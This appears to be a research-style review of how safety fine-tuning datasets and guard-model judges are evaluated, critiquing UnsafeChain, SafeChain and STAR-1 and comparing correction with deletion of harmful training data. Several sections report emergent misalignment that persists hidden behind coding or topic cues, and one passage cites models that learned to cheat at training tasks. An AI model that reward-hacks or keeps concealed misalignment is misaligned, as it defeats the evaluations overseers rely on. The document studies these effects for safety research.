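With 100 prompts, a score of 48% isn't clearly better than a score of 44%. Detecting a difference of that size requires about 1,200 prompts or a better method of comparison.

Pairing is such a method, and it costs nothing when both models have answered the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for almost every model, and this shared difficulty cancels out if the developer subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt. The standard error is then

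$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{SD_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $SD_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences. Suppose model A is safe on 44 of 100 prompts and model B on 48. Both are safe on 40 of the prompts and both are unsafe on another 48, so A alone is safe on 4 and B alone on 8. The standard deviation is 0.34, the standard error is 3.4 points and the margin is about 7 points, half what it was before. The difference of 4 points is still too small to be convincing. Only 12 prompts separate the models, and 12 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 about 39% of the time.

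*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable and publishing the paired differences with their standard errors. Readers can't calculate these themselves unless they have the results for each prompt. Averaging several answers or several versions of a model reduces noise further. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paired difference between two models was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. After the researchers averaged each model's results over five consecutive saved copies from its training, the difference was 3.5 standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation methods are 40 to 60% too small, so published error bars call for some caution.

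A paired test can show that two trained models differ, but the developer wants to know whether two datasets differ. Training is partly random too. A number called the seed fixes its random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a different seed produces a different model from the same data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data with the same settings, then gave each version 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% and another with 82%. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers rather than in training, but it is as large as many published differences between datasets.

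To tell whether a difference in safety comes from the data or from chance, researchers can train several models on each dataset and compare the gap between the group averages with the spread within each group. This is expensive, and many papers train only one model per dataset. Other details of the setup can matter just as much. For example, Tomar and colleagues could not reproduce one of SafeChain's published gains when they retrained the model with a different method and shorter answers.

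### How often guard models and judges are wrong

All these calculations depend on the labels being correct. Jiang and colleagues checked four automatic methods against human labels for answers from six reasoning models. Llama Guard matched the human labels 88.2% of the time, while a search for stock refusal phrases matched only 70.2%. These figures cover only the clearer cases, because the researchers had first removed 88 of the 360 answers whose human label was "unsure".

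A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake a guard model makes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested four guard models on about 1,200 items, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. WildGuard missed 10.9% and wrongly flagged 13.1%, although its training data overlapped with one of the test sources. Most of the items were prompts and online posts, so the rates for model answers may differ. In Meta's own tests, for instance, Llama Guard 3 missed far fewer unsafe English answers.

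Errors of this size can change a safety score considerably. If the true harmful-response rate is $h$, the guard misses a share $m$ of harmful answers and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the measured rate is

$$h(1-m) + (1-h)f$$

With Hu's error rates, the two guards would give these results for the same models:

| True harmful-response rate | Llama Guard 3 measures | WildGuard measures |
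|---|---|---|
| 50% (before safety training) | 35% | 51% |
| 10% (after safety training) | 11% | 21% |
| Improvement: 40 points | 24 points | 30 points |

Both guards detect the improvement but understate it, and they give different estimates of how safe the model is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends publishing a judge's rates of false approval and false rejection, measured against trusted labels. Readers could use those rates to make this kind of correction.

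The calculation assumes that the guard makes the same mistakes with every model, which may not be true after training has changed a model's style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Refusals and corrections often begin with an apology, so a model trained on them might score higher for its style as well as its content.

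The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave to harmful requests, most of them under attack. It then tested four guard models and judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the automatic labels were only slightly better than a coin toss. However, the human labels covered only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This leaves out most plain refusals, which are much easier to classify, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary safety scores are random. The paper also describes its data incorrectly, reporting 1,437 harmful answers and a harmful share of 78%, although 1,437 is 22% of the total.

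### When one guard does every job

Mistakes are harder to detect when guard models from the same family are used both to build a dataset and to grade the models trained on it. Tomar and colleagues used the original Llama Guard to find prompts that a model answered unsafely. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers, then used Llama Guard to approve or reject the rewrites. After training, they graded the models with Llama Guard 3.

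If the Llama Guard family tends to miss harmful financial advice, few examples of it reach the rewriter, a harmful correction can pass the check, and the trained model's bad advice counts as safe in the final test. The training data also contain only rewrites that Llama Guard accepted, so part of any gain may come from a closer match to what the guard accepts. GPT-4.1 similarly both wrote the corrections and graded some of the trained models' answers for alignment, factual accuracy and working code.

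The gains could still be real, and a large gain is unlikely to come from circularity alone. But nobody checked the corrections by hand, and Tomar and colleagues list their dependence on automatic grading as a limitation. Human grading of even a few hundred answers would help. So would a judge from another company, though perhaps less than expected, because judges tend to fail on the same answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges had misclassified an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%. The judges were also wrong about the answers to some requests even when they agreed almost unanimously.

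### Repairs that look complete

A safety test misses bad behaviour that its prompts don't bring out, even if every response is labelled correctly. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers, with at least three training runs for each mixture. They asked each model the eight standard questions 100 times, first plainly and then with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the coding data.

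| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The misalignment was still there despite the good data. A cue from the training data brought it out, even in answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. A developer who asked only the plain questions, without the cue, would conclude that the good data had made the bad data almost harmless.

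The cue can be an everyday topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good data after the bad data removed nearly all of the misalignment, and worked much better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had trained only on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 good chat examples. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of their answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for plain questions. In the original experiments on insecure code, coding cues had raised the rate from 20% to 65%.

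Repair may be less thorough in realistic systems. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others on models that had learned to cheat at their training tasks. Safety training on chat prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Hidden misalignment is easiest to find when the developer knows what the bad examples looked like, because she can use the same topics and formats in her test prompts. If she has deleted or corrected most of the bad examples but missed some, she may not know which topics and formats to try.

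Rao and colleagues give a different warning, about the length of the answers. They took 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. They also tried the opposite order, and they tested the model repeatedly during training with 50 answers to each of the eight questions. At first, repair seemed very easy. Misalignment fell sharply within 40 safe examples, and in one version it did not return when the model trained on the risky answers again.

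They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length and repeated the experiment, the repaired model could become misaligned again, so the apparent lasting protection had depended on the difference in length.

The abstract goes further and says that rapid realignment itself largely disappeared once the lengths matched. The paper's results mainly support the narrower conclusion that the repair no longer lasted, and one caption still describes realignment soon after the change. The main experiments also use only one model and one dataset, and the paper reports misalignment rates only in graphs. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. The researchers misaligned three models with 12 datasets, then tried to repair each one with 12 sets of good data. Misalignment was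 low after most repairs, whether or not the good data resembled the bad.

Good data can therefore probably repair a model quickly, at least on standard questions, but Rao and colleagues' point about length still applies to corrections. A correction that explains a risk and suggests an alternative is often longer than the original answer, while a stock refusal is usually much shorter. Unless an experiment matches the lengths, it can't separate the effect of safer content from that of longer answers.

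## Do corrected answers to hard prompts beat collections of already safe answers?

A common way to build safety data is to sample answers from a capable model and keep only the safe ones. Tomar and colleagues built UnsafeChain because they think this filtering discards the most useful prompts, the ones a model is most likely to get wrong. They expect the loss of these prompts to matter most for weak models. A strong reasoning model may only need to learn the habit of thinking about safety, which easy prompts can teach, and can then work out hard cases itself. They argue that a weak model has to see hard cases in training.

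Their models were safer than models trained on two rival datasets, but almost entirely on tests that shared a source with the training data. The experiment also changed many things besides the difficulty of the prompts.

### SafeChain's filter

Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, the larger of the two rival datasets, from 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts. These were split equally among plain harmful requests, harmful jailbreaks, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. R1-70B, a large reasoning model from DeepSeek, answered each prompt five times. The researchers kept a prompt only if Llama Guard labelled all five answers safe, then picked one answer at random. This left 40,000 examples, each with the model's reasoning and its final answer.

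The final counts support part of Tomar and colleagues' argument, since the selection removed harmful prompts disproportionately. The finished dataset is missing about 31% of the plain harmful requests and 26% of the harmful jailbreaks, compared with 12% of the harmless prompts.

However, most of the harmful prompts passed the filter, which only shows that they were easy for R1-70B. The small models later trained on SafeChain are less safe than R1-70B. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1-70B gave safe answers to 55% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, and R1-7B to 36%. SafeChain therefore probably contains many prompts that are easy for the model that wrote the answers but hard for the models that learn from them. Tomar and colleagues also describe SafeChain as consisting only of harmful instructions, but 22,112 of its 40,000 prompts are harmless.

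### How Tomar and colleagues built UnsafeChain

UnsafeChain's prompts come from six public datasets. R1-8B, another small DeepSeek model, answered each prompt. The researchers discarded the prompts whose answers Llama Guard labelled safe, had GPT-4.1 answer the rest, and kept the new answers that Llama Guard labelled safe.

| Source | Type of prompt | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 10,000 |
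| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,000 |
| HH-RLHF | General alignment examples | 1,000 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 774 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 617 |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests | 213 |
| Total | | 13,604 |

The procedure the paper describes can't account for all of these examples. According to its description of a smaller subset, only 126 of the 213 StrongREJECT prompts had produced an unsafe answer. The researchers kept another 100 prompts for testing, which brings the total to 313, the size of the whole benchmark in another paper's tests, so they probably split the benchmark without removing the easy prompts. The mathematics and coding examples are also hard to explain, because Llama Guard checks for harmful content and would be unlikely to flag a wrong sum. The paper mentions "hallucinated" answers as well as unsafe ones, but its pipeline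 has no step for finding them.

The paper also defines hard prompts as those that always produce unsafe answers, but its pipeline shows only one answer per prompt. A prompt that produces unsafe answers half the time would often be counted as hard on that basis. The prompts were hard for R1-8B but may not be hard for the other models in the experiment.

The paper prints the instructions GPT-4.1 received for correcting unsafe answers, and they include the user's prompt but not the unsafe answer. The accompanying text mentions a reference answer, but the instructions have no place for one. As printed, they required GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning in the style of the R1 models and then give a new answer that was safe, ethical and factually accurate. The result still counts as a correction, but GPT-4.1 couldn't respond to R1-8B's mistake itself, which affected only which prompts GPT-4.1 answered.

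For the same reason, the dataset doesn't directly train models to "recover" from unsafe answers, although the paper says it does. Each training example has only a prompt, some reasoning and a safe answer, so there is nothing unsafe to recover from. *AdvChain* includes examples in which the reasoning drifts towards harm and then corrects itself, much as Xu and colleagues did with partly harmful answers.

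### The safety results

The second comparison dataset was STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples that Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) selected for quality from about 41,000. Tomar and colleagues trained R1-8B, R1-7B and R1-1.5B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters) on each dataset, going through it twice. They used LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of the whole model.

The table shows the percentage of safe answers on each test, according to Llama Guard 3.

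| Test | Model | No extra training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Full UnsafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | R1-8B | 64.8 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 77.2 |
| | R1-7B | 60.8 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 74.8 |
| | R1-1.5B | 38.4 | 50.8 | 36.4 | 64.8 |
| StrongREJECT | R1-8B | 31.6 | 42.5 | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| | R1-7B | 31.9 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 58.0 |
| | R1-1.5B | 9.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 48.0 |
| WildChat | R1-8B | 95.0 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.5 |
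| | R1-7B | 95.5 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| | R1-1.5B | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| JailbreakBench | R1-8B | 53.0 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| | R1-7B | 52.0 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| | R1-1.5B | 1.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 53.0 |

WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT both supplied training prompts for UnsafeChain, and the full dataset has the highest score in all six of their rows. The best evidence for UnsafeChain is on WildJailbreak, where the full dataset leads SafeChain by 9 to 14 points, more than the margin of about 8 points for a test with 250 prompts. Familiarity with the source can't easily explain this lead, because SafeChain's prompts all come from WildJailbreak too.

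The StrongREJECT results are less clear. UnsafeChain had an advantage because neither rival contains StrongREJECT prompts. Some of the scores also seem to come from different sets of prompts. After SafeChain training, R1-8B scored 42.49% before rounding, which matches 133 out of 313 but can't be a whole number of answers out of 100. R1-7B's SafeChain score and both models' scores before training also fit 313 prompts but not 100. Those four results probably cover the whole benchmark, and the others only the 100 test prompts. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 58% against 27%, but it makes UnsafeChain's 6.5-point lead over SafeChain on R1-8B hard to interpret. UnsafeChain leads STAR-1 by only one point on the same model.

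The advantage disappears on WildChat and JailbreakBench, which supplied no training data. Averaged over the three models, full UnsafeChain leads SafeChain by 11.9 points on WildJailbreak, 0.2 on JailbreakBench and zero on WildChat. WildChat leaves little room for improvement because all three models already scored about 95%. JailbreakBench leaves plenty of room, but training on any of the three datasets still produces scores within about three points of each other for every model.

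R1-1.5B's JailbreakBench score of 1% before training looks like an error, because Wang and colleagues measured 19% for the same model. The apparent gain of about 50 points from every dataset is therefore unreliable.

The results for ability are mixed. Training R1-7B on the full UnsafeChain dataset raised its score on the coding test HumanEval from 37% to 49% and on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 50.5% to 56%. However, UnsafeChain contains mathematics and coding examples, and neither rival dataset was built to include any, so these gains are weak evidence for the value of safety corrections. GPT-4.1's ratings of the models' coherence fell by 3.5 to 7 points. R1-8B's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA dropped from 37% to 10%. Tomar and colleagues blame that drop largely on their method of extracting the chosen option from the text. Extraction probably did fail, because some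 R1-7B models scored below 1%, which is worse than random guessing.

### The count of 21 wins

According to the abstract, UnsafeChain consistently outperformed earlier datasets, with "21 wins out of 36 settings" (12 scores for each of three models). In the body of the paper, the figure of 21 refers only to a comparison between STAR-1 and UnsafeChain-Selected-1K, a subset of 1,000 hard examples, for which the paper reports 21 wins, 14 losses and one tie. Counting the cells in the paper's results tables gives a different tally.

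| Comparison | All 36 scores (wins–losses–ties) | 12 safety scores | WildChat and JailbreakBench only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hard examples against STAR-1, as stated | 21–14–1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 1,000 hard examples against STAR-1, recounted | 15–17–4 | 5–7–0 | 3–3–0 |
| Full UnsafeChain against STAR-1 | 25–10–1 | 10–2–0 | 4–2–0 |
| Full UnsafeChain against SafeChain | 26–10–0 | 9–3–0 | 3–3–0 |

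The subset of hard examples lost slightly more often than it won, both overall and on safety. It did worst with R1-7B, where it won two comparisons and lost eight. The full dataset did better than the abstract suggests, with 25 wins against STAR-1. But counting wins gives a half-point lead the same weight as a 44-point lead, and many of the differences are too small to mean much.

The mistake matters because Tomar and colleagues use this comparison between two datasets of the same size to argue that corrected answers to hard prompts are better, per example, than carefully selected safe answers. Their tables don't support that, and they report that 1,000 random UnsafeChain examples had mixed results against STAR-1. The full UnsafeChain dataset does beat STAR-1, but it has almost 14 times as many examples.

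### Were the rivals given a fair chance?

Tomar and colleagues trained their own models on the rival datasets so that every model would have the same training and testing conditions. This is good practice, but the models they trained on rival data did far worse than those the datasets' creators had trained. The table compares the percentages of safe answers on StrongREJECT.

| Model | Training data | SafeChain's creators | STAR-1's creators | UnsafeChain's creators |
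|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | None added | 36.4 | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| R1-7B | SafeChain | 53.4 | 64.9 | 26.5 |
| R1-7B | STAR-1 | – | 99.0 | 31.0 |
| R1-8B | None added | 46.6 | 59.1 | 31.6 |
| R1-8B | SafeChain | 62.3 | – | 42.5 |
| R1-8B | STAR-1 | – | 100.0 | 48.0 |

SafeChain made R1-7B safer in two experiments and less safe in the third. STAR-1 brought both models close to a perfect score in its original experiments, well above UnsafeChain's best, but it did not make R1-7B safer in the rerun.

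Tomar and colleagues list several reasons they may have failed to reproduce SafeChain's results, including LoRA, shorter answers, random variation, different hardware and missing details about the original setup. They suggest that R1-7B in particular may have declined because SafeChain covers only WildJailbreak prompts and because Qwen-based models like R1-7B are unusually sensitive to fine-tuning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the same model on the same data, its score rose by 29 points, so neither the data nor the model can fully explain the decline.

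Some evidence does suggest that SafeChain's coverage is too narrow. In *STAR-S* (2026), training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-14B's safety score on WildJailbreak from 43% to 98% but lowered it on the plain harmful requests in AdvBench from 98% to 80%. Narrow data may do more damage to a model that already handles plain requests well.

The learning rate is another likely cause, although Tomar and colleagues don't mention it. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher than ordinary fine-tuning does, and people often keep the lower rate by mistake. Tomar and colleagues used LoRA with a rate of 0.00001. SafeChain's and STAR-1's creators used the same rate, but they trained all of the model's weights, according to Tomar and colleagues and STAR-1's paper. Tomar and colleagues also added LoRA weights only to the attention layers (the parts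 that relate each token to the others), which Thinking Machines found less effective than adding them throughout the model.

LoRA isn't necessarily the problem. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that it can make reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning does. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used LoRA with the same size and placement as in the UnsafeChain experiments but ten times the learning rate. With about 1,200 examples, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 11.5% to 2.1%. Although the model was different, this result suggests that 1,000 STAR-1 examples could have had a much larger effect at a higher learning rate.

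A low learning rate does the most harm to models trained on small datasets, because they also get fewer training steps. Each model was trained for two passes through its dataset, whereas the STAR-1 paper used five. With two passes, the models trained on UnsafeChain processed almost 14 times as many examples as those trained on STAR-1. This could explain much of the full UnsafeChain dataset's lead over STAR-1, but not its lead over SafeChain, which is about three times as large as UnsafeChain.

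The limit on answer length may have hurt SafeChain instead. Tomar and colleagues report stopping answers at 1,024 tokens, but the code in their appendix sets the limit at 512. Reasoning models often need more than that to reach a final answer. Before any safety training, R1-7B scored only 50.5% on MATH-500, compared with 86.2% in the STAR-1 paper, as would be expected if many answers were incomplete.

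If the length limit cuts an answer short, the guard model may receive only the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found that 22% of R1 models' answers on StrongREJECT combined unsafe reasoning with a safe final answer, and cutting off the end of such an answer removes the safe part. The limit may favour UnsafeChain if GPT-4.1 wrote shorter reasoning than R1-70B, but the UnsafeChain paper doesn't report the lengths.

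SafeChain's ability scores are another sign that something went wrong in the rerun. R1-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 79% to 28% after SafeChain training, whereas Jiang and colleagues saw it fall only from 81.0% to 79.5%. The model may have learned to reason for longer and run out of space, or stopped giving its answers in the expected format. Either way, its safety score of 26.5% is weak evidence about SafeChain.

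### Hard prompts or a stronger author?

Even with perfect baselines, the experiment couldn't show why UnsafeChain worked. UnsafeChain's harmful prompts were harder than SafeChain's, but its answers also came from GPT-4.1 instead of R1-70B, and the two datasets differ in size and mix of topics. Tomar and colleagues conclude that hard prompts "appear to be a crucial factor", but they didn't test GPT-4.1's answers to easy prompts, which might have worked just as well.

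Gupta and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of hard prompts. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each from the model they planned to train. They labeled each answer safe or harmful by a vote of three guard models and used the share of harmful answers as the prompt's difficulty score. They kept only the prompts that produced both safe and harmful answers, 2,388 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each prompt, they used one of the model's own safe answers as the training answer.

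They then trained one copy of each model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. The two halves had the same author and the same number of examples, and any prompt that appeared in both had the same answer. In a second version, they added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, with answers that complied.

| Model | Harmless prompts added? | Jailbreak success, hardest half | Jailbreak success, random half | Refusal of harmless prompts, hardest half | Refusal of harmless prompts, random half |
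|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No | 2.1% | 3.1% | 83.8% | 78.6% |
| 8B | Yes | 5.1% | 7.9% | 49.0% | 30.0% |
| 3B | No | 1.1% | 0.9% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| 3B | Yes | 3.4% | 6.8% | 66.2% | 52.4% |

Without the added harmless prompts, nearly every jailbreak failed after training on either half, so the two halves worked about equally well. With them, fewer jailbreaks succeeded after training on the hardest half than on the random half. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that hard prompts made models safer even when every prompt had the same stock refusal. The random half contained only prompts the model had failed at least once, so a comparison with easy prompts might have shown a larger difference.

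However, the models trained on the hardest prompts also refused many more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so some of their safety gain may come from general caution. Gupta and colleagues describe the choice of prompts as a trade-off and don't recommend the hardest half in every case. They tested only two models, both from the Llama family, and report results from a single training seed.

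Training on UnsafeChain could also make models refuse harmless prompts, but none of Tomar and colleagues' 11 benchmarks measures over-refusal, either for UnsafeChain or for the rival datasets. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a version of R1-7B trained on one of those rivals, STAR-1, refused 36.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

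The answers also seem to matter a great deal, even when the prompts are supposedly easy. As a control, Jiang and colleagues built a second dataset with the same 40,000 prompts as SafeChain but with safe answers from GPT-3.5. Training on it raised R1-7B's safety score to 95% on StrongREJECT and 97% on WildJailbreak, while SafeChain's answers raised it only to 53% and 61%. The results for R1-8B were similar. So with different answers, prompts that had passed SafeChain's filter could produce a much larger gain than UnsafeChain did.

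GPT-3.5's answers weren't in the long-reasoning style of the R1 models, so training on them may have taught the models to skip their reasoning, which alone makes them safer. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had better judgement about safety. When Jiang and colleagues forced the original R1-7B to leave its reasoning empty, its StrongREJECT score rose from 36% to almost 100% without any training. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers also made R1-7B much worse at coding. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, whereas training on SafeChain left it unchanged.

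Tomar and colleagues could tell the two explanations apart by adding two datasets of the same size as a hard-prompt version of UnsafeChain. In the first, GPT-4.1 would answer prompts that R1-8B already handles safely. In the second, R1-8B would answer the hard prompts itself, and it should often be able to produce a safe answer with enough attempts. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the 8B model gave harmful answers on all 64 tries for only five of the 5,000 jailbreaks. The R1 models are less safe and would fail more often, so Tomar and colleagues would have to leave some of the hardest prompts out of both hard-prompt datasets to keep the comparison fair.

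## Does correcting harmful training examples beat deleting them?

Two experiments isolate the effect of correction better than the UnsafeChain comparison did, because each starts with one set of bad answers and compares removing them with replacing them. Replacing them worked better in both. In the more detailed experiment, deleting the bad answers had almost no effect, but good answers to entirely different questions gave much of the same benefit as corrections.

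### Excluding or replacing a model's own failures

Fine-tuning on a harmless task, such as school mathematics, can weaken a model's safety training. Mixing in some of the original safety data helps prevent this, but developers rarely publish it, so one group of researchers had models produce a substitute.

The researchers told a model that it had refused a request on a topic such as theft or self-harm, and asked it to repeat the request. No such request existed, so the model invented one. They did this 512 times for each of 38 topics, removed near-duplicates and requests that were off topic or oddly worded, and had the same model answer the rest. WildGuard then flagged the unsafe answers. The researchers made one version of the dataset by deleting the flagged examples, and another by keeping those requests and having the model answer them again.

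The researchers call these new answers revisions, but the instruction used to produce them contained only the request, a statement that it was harmful, and an order to refuse it, not the original answer. The new answers are refusals in the model's own words, so the experiment compares deletion with refusal rather than with useful correction. One of the researchers' examples of a harmful output is a murder scene that Llama 3 agreed to write for a user working on a crime novel. If WildGuard flagged that answer, its replacement trained the model to refuse the novelist's request. The comparison includes no over-refusal score, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

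The researchers then fine-tuned each model on five harmless tasks with the safety data mixed in. The table gives the average harmful-response rates afterwards.

| Safety data in the mixture | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| Self-generated, unsafe answers kept | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Self-generated, unsafe answers excluded | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Self-generated, unsafe answers replaced with refusals | 0.58% | 0.50% |

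For Llama 3, the gap between exclusion and replacement is much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was less than one point. Replacement left the model safer than it had been before fine-tuning, when its rate was about 3.7%. With replacement, Llama 3 scored about two points lower on the mathematics task GSM8K than with exclusion, and its accuracy on the other four tasks changed by less than half a point. OLMo 2 was already so safe that there was little to replace, and the difference of 0.05 points between the two methods is no larger than the variation between runs.

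Llama 3's gain isn't due to the new answers alone. Difficult cases could make up as much as half of the safety data in the replacement version, so it contained many more hard prompts than the version with exclusions. As in the DataRx experiment, those prompts may explain much of the improvement. Another problem is that WildGuard both flagged the unsafe answers and graded the trained models, though this probably matters less than it did for UnsafeChain, since most guard models can recognise a plain refusal as safe.

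### The same questions, with bad answers deleted or corrected

The other experiment, by a single researcher, controls more of these differences. It concerns emergent misalignment instead of compliance with harmful requests. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 13,698 examples, about half of them bad medical advice and half ordinary chat. Before training, the researcher picked a random quarter of the bad examples (1,712) and prepared three datasets. One kept those examples, one left them out, and one paired the same questions with correct answers.

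Everything else stayed the same. Each model trained for 857 steps, so deleting examples didn't shorten training. The researcher trained three models on each dataset, each with a different seed. Each model gave 20 answers to each of 56 open-ended questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers. The researcher repeated the comparison with half of the bad examples deleted or corrected.

A language model wrote the 1,712 corrections, and GPT-4.1 checked that they stayed on topic and contained no bad advice. Only 8 failed GPT-4.1's stricter standard, and the researcher left those in. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 7.9% of the corrections, so the corrected dataset was mostly right but contained some doubtful answers.

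The second column below follows from the sizes of the datasets.

| Treatment of the bad medical advice | Share of bad advice in the final dataset | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| All kept | 50% | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 25% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate by nine points. Deleting them instead lowered it by less than two points, a drop too small to distinguish from no change with three training runs. Deleting half of the bad examples produced a detectable drop, but only of about two points.

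Correction also dilutes the remaining bad advice more than deletion does, because it keeps the dataset at its full size, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the table, models were more misaligned after half of the bad examples were deleted than after a quarter were corrected, even though deletion left a smaller share of bad advice (33% against 37.5%). Since all the models trained for the same number of steps, those with half deleted also trained on fewer bad examples in total.

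Correcting a quarter of the bad advice reduced the damage but left most of it. The researcher also had judges rate the models' answers to 200 medical questions outside the training data. GPT-4o gave the original Qwen model 93 out of 100. Models trained on all the bad advice scored between 36 and 40, and those trained with a quarter of it corrected scored between 53 and 55.

### Which part of a correction does the work?

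A corrected answer differs from a bad one in both wording and advice, and either could have caused the improvement. The researcher tested the effect of wording alone by having the rewriter thoroughly rephrase the bad answers while preserving every claim. The paraphrases had no clear benefit, so new wording from a capable model isn't enough if the advice is still bad.

The result might also have depended on this particular rewriter. The medical dataset pairs each bad answer with a good answer to the same question, and the researcher used those good answers in place of the rewriter's corrections. They worked about as well. A developer who already has good answers to the same questions may therefore not need a rewriter.

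The next control tested whether the good answers have to address the same questions as the bad ones they replace. The researcher deleted the 1,712 bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. Over six training runs, the misalignment rate averaged 3.8 points lower than with deletion alone, but 5.1 points higher than with corrections. The gap between new questions and corrections was statistically clear in the first three runs. In the next three it was larger, at 6.6 points, but it varied so much between runs that it could have been chance ($p = 0.11$). The researcher had not planned to pool the six runs, so the averages are only descriptive. They suggest that correct medical answers help on any question, and that correcting the original questions probably helps a little more.

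The researcher then moved further from medicine, using questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The answers came from three sources: the site's original respondents, the rewriter given a neutral instruction, and the rewriter told to answer as a careful, honest assistant that avoids harm.

| What took the place of the deleted quarter | Misaligned answers |
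|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8% |
| Human answers to unrelated questions | 26.3% |
| Rewriter's answers to unrelated questions, neutral instruction | 21.8% |
| Rewriter's answers to unrelated questions, safety instruction | About 21% |
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 19.5% |

The safety instruction made almost no difference. Its estimated effect was a reduction of 0.85 points, with a confidence interval of −1.9 to +0.2. That interval falls entirely within the 4.5-point margin the researcher had set for treating two results as equivalent. So a rewriter that gives sound answers doesn't seem to need a safety instruction, at least on everyday questions like these. The result might not carry over to dangerous requests, where an accurate answer can still be harmful.

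The results for the human answers are harder to reconcile with the researcher's conclusion that correct data causes the reduction. Stack Exchange users had accepted these answers, so most were presumably correct, yet they lowered the rate by only half a point compared with plain deletion. The interval runs from a reduction of 5.6 points to an increase of 4.5, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The rewriter's neutral answers to the same questions did 4.5 points better than the human ones. Scores from two of the three judges supported that difference, and the third judge's scores left it unresolved. If the difference is real, something besides correctness matters. Answers written in the style of a helpful assistant may do more than forum posts to restore the model's behavior from before the bad training.

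In a final variation, the researcher added the safety-instructed answers about bicycles, pets and other topics to the full dataset. Misalignment fell from 28.5% to 22.7%, about two thirds of the improvement from correcting a quarter of the medical answers. The quality of the models' medical advice hardly changed, whereas corrections had improved that too.

### Other models and other kinds of bad data

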